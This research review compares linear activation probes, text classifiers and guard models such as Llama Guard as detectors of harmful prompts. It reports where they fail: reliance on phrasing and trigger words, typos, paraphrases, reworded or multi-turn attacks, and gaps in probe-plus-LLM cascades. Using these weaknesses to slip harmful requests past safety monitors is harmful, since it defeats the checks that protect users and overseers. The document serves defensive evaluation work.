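If harmful and harmless training prompts differ in style, a probe can separate them without representing harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested for this in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. A linear-style classifier on the last token in the last layer was more than 98% accurate on new prompts from its training datasets, but it did far worse on harmful prompts from other datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, one version of the classifier detected 41.7% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and another detected 15.2%.

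To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded these harmless prompts so they no longer followed the pattern of the originals. The table shows the share of prompts that the classifier labelled correctly when the originals came from AdvBench.

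| Model | Harmful original | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama classifier flagged about four in five harmless prompts because they were phrased like harmful ones. It could get the prompts with new phrasing right without detecting harm, because it tended to call anything unfamiliar harmless, including most harmful prompts from other datasets. The classifiers also reacted to trigger words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with violent words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A typo in such a word could remove the classifier's cue even when the monitored model has recovered the word's meaning.

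Wang and colleagues also compared probes with Naive Bayes, a simple method that uses the frequencies of words and short word sequences. Its accuracy was 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. However, the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, where almost any method works. The result shows that the datasets are easy to separate by wording, but not that probes and Naive Bayes would fail on the same prompts.

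Changing the layer didn't solve the problem. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier recognized 23.3% of AdvBench prompts when it read the first layer, 31.7% when it read a middle layer and 41.7% when it read the last. In Gemma and Qwen, the middle layer did slightly better than the last. On familiar datasets, even first-layer activations, where word assembly has barely begun, gave 94% to 98% accuracy, so a classifier evidently doesn't need a representation of what the request means to score that high.

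The models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them directly. Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly across two harmless and two harmful datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. It is plausible that the models understand harmfulness, but the researchers didn't ask them about the rewritten harmless prompts, so a model that reacted to phrasing, as the probes did, would also have passed.

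### Better training pairs help, up to a point

Putting misleading cues in both classes corrects for them. XSTest, which contains the Python question, pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on XSTest for four base models, using the average activations of the last eight tokens. He tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen in training, and gave the same examples to several text-only classifiers.

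The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters. This is a much clearer advantage for activations than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. The lead shrank on OR-Bench, a collection made by other researchers, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64.

The probes still reacted to how harmful a prompt sounded. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, which sound harmful by design, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Thresholds also didn't transfer well between prompt collections. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

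### Guard models are sensitive to wording too

A text classifier that matches a probe on average can be just as unstable when the wording changes. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models on a language model's replies and paraphrases of those replies. In their example, a guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 0.98 safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

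Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict on at least one paraphrase for 50% of the replies it had confidently labeled unsafe, but for only 0.25% of those it had confidently labeled safe. The 50% figure is probably based on few replies. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some may not have meant the same as the original replies.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. Llama Guard's average rate of changed verdicts fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on a separate safety test rose by two points. In styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk, its verdicts became more consistent on unsafe replies but slightly less consistent on safe ones. Training on paraphrases helps text classifiers much as training on typing errors helps probes, and neither type of detector is inherently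 robust to changes in wording.

Another weakness of using a general-purpose model to judge prompts is that its results depend on how its own instructions are worded. Fomin tested four versions of the judge's instructions on the same prompts. Detection of hidden malicious instructions ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false alarms, to 93%, with 18.9% false alarms.

### Why the comparisons disagree

How much better probes do than text classifiers depends a good deal on how strong the classifier is. Tsatsos compared probes with counts of words and characters. Mishra and colleagues also found that probes beat word counts, but the advantage mostly disappeared against sentence embeddings, except on persuasive prompts. Showing that activations contain more information than the text requires comparing probes with a text classifier that can represent meaning.

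Training data matters just as much. Fomin compared a probe with Llama Guard at similar false-alarm rates (3.7% and 3.0%, respectively). The probe caught 26 percentage points more of the malicious instructions hidden in other text. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests, which Meta had trained it to detect, while the probe caught 64.7%. Because the two detectors had learned different tasks from different examples, the results show which detector, as trained, suits each task, but not whether activations or text are the better input.

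The table sets out how the studies differ on these points.

| Study | Rival trained on the same examples? | Same false-alarm rate? | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* | No | No, AUROC only | Typos, word order, translation |
| Mishra and colleagues | Yes, except Llama Guard and Jev | Yes | Surface rewording, persuasion, disguises |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No, accuracy only | Replaced words, new phrasing |
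| Tsatsos | Yes | No, mainly AUROC | New collection of prompts |
| Fomin | No | Nearly | New collections of prompts |
| David and colleagues | No text classifier in the typo test | Yes | Typing errors |

The only study of typing errors at a fixed false-alarm rate found that the probe lost 12 points, but it did not test a text classifier. We therefore don't know whether a word counter or guard model would have lost more or less on the same messages. The comparison would be easy to run, since it needs only the same training prompts, the same misspelt test prompts and a few standard classifiers.

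### Gemini probes alongside language-model classifiers

Google's work on Gemini treats probes and text classifiers as complementary. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes for cyberattack requests with Gemini models that were given the prompt and told to classify it. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows errors for Flash as a classifier, for the probe the researchers selected for further tests, and for a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens. The selected probe computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

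| Prompts | Flash as classifier | Selected probe | Linear average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Very long | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Spread over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
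| Reworded by another model | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.04% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The weighted error is so low because false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks. By this measure, the best probes came close to Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) and beat the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%). The paper says one probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results, Flash and Pro were ahead of every probe.

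The row for reworded attacks is the most relevant to questions about wording, and there the selected probe missed twice as many attacks as Flash did. Another version of the probe, which takes the highest-scoring token for each attention head, missed only 23.0%. The way a probe combines tokens can therefore matter more than whether the detector reads activations or text. However, the reworded prompts differ from the originals in far more than spelling, and Kramár and colleagues did not test typing errors.

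The probe's great advantage is price. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a language model. With a probe score *s* and two thresholds, the rule is:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{attack} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

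Passing about 8% of prompts from the probe to the language model gave a lower error than using either alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the two detectors clearly make different mistakes, so they can correct each other.

Whether a cascade would also protect against typos depends on how far they lower the probe's score. If a typo moves a malicious prompt from a high score into the middle range, the cascade sends it to the language model, which will usually interpret it correctly. If the score drops below τ₁, the cascade lets the prompt through without this second check. In David and colleagues' tests, the scores of some malicious prompts fell by about half the scale, so they could skip the middle range. Lowering τ₁ would catch more of these prompts, but it would also send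 more harmless ones to the language model, which uses more compute than the probe.
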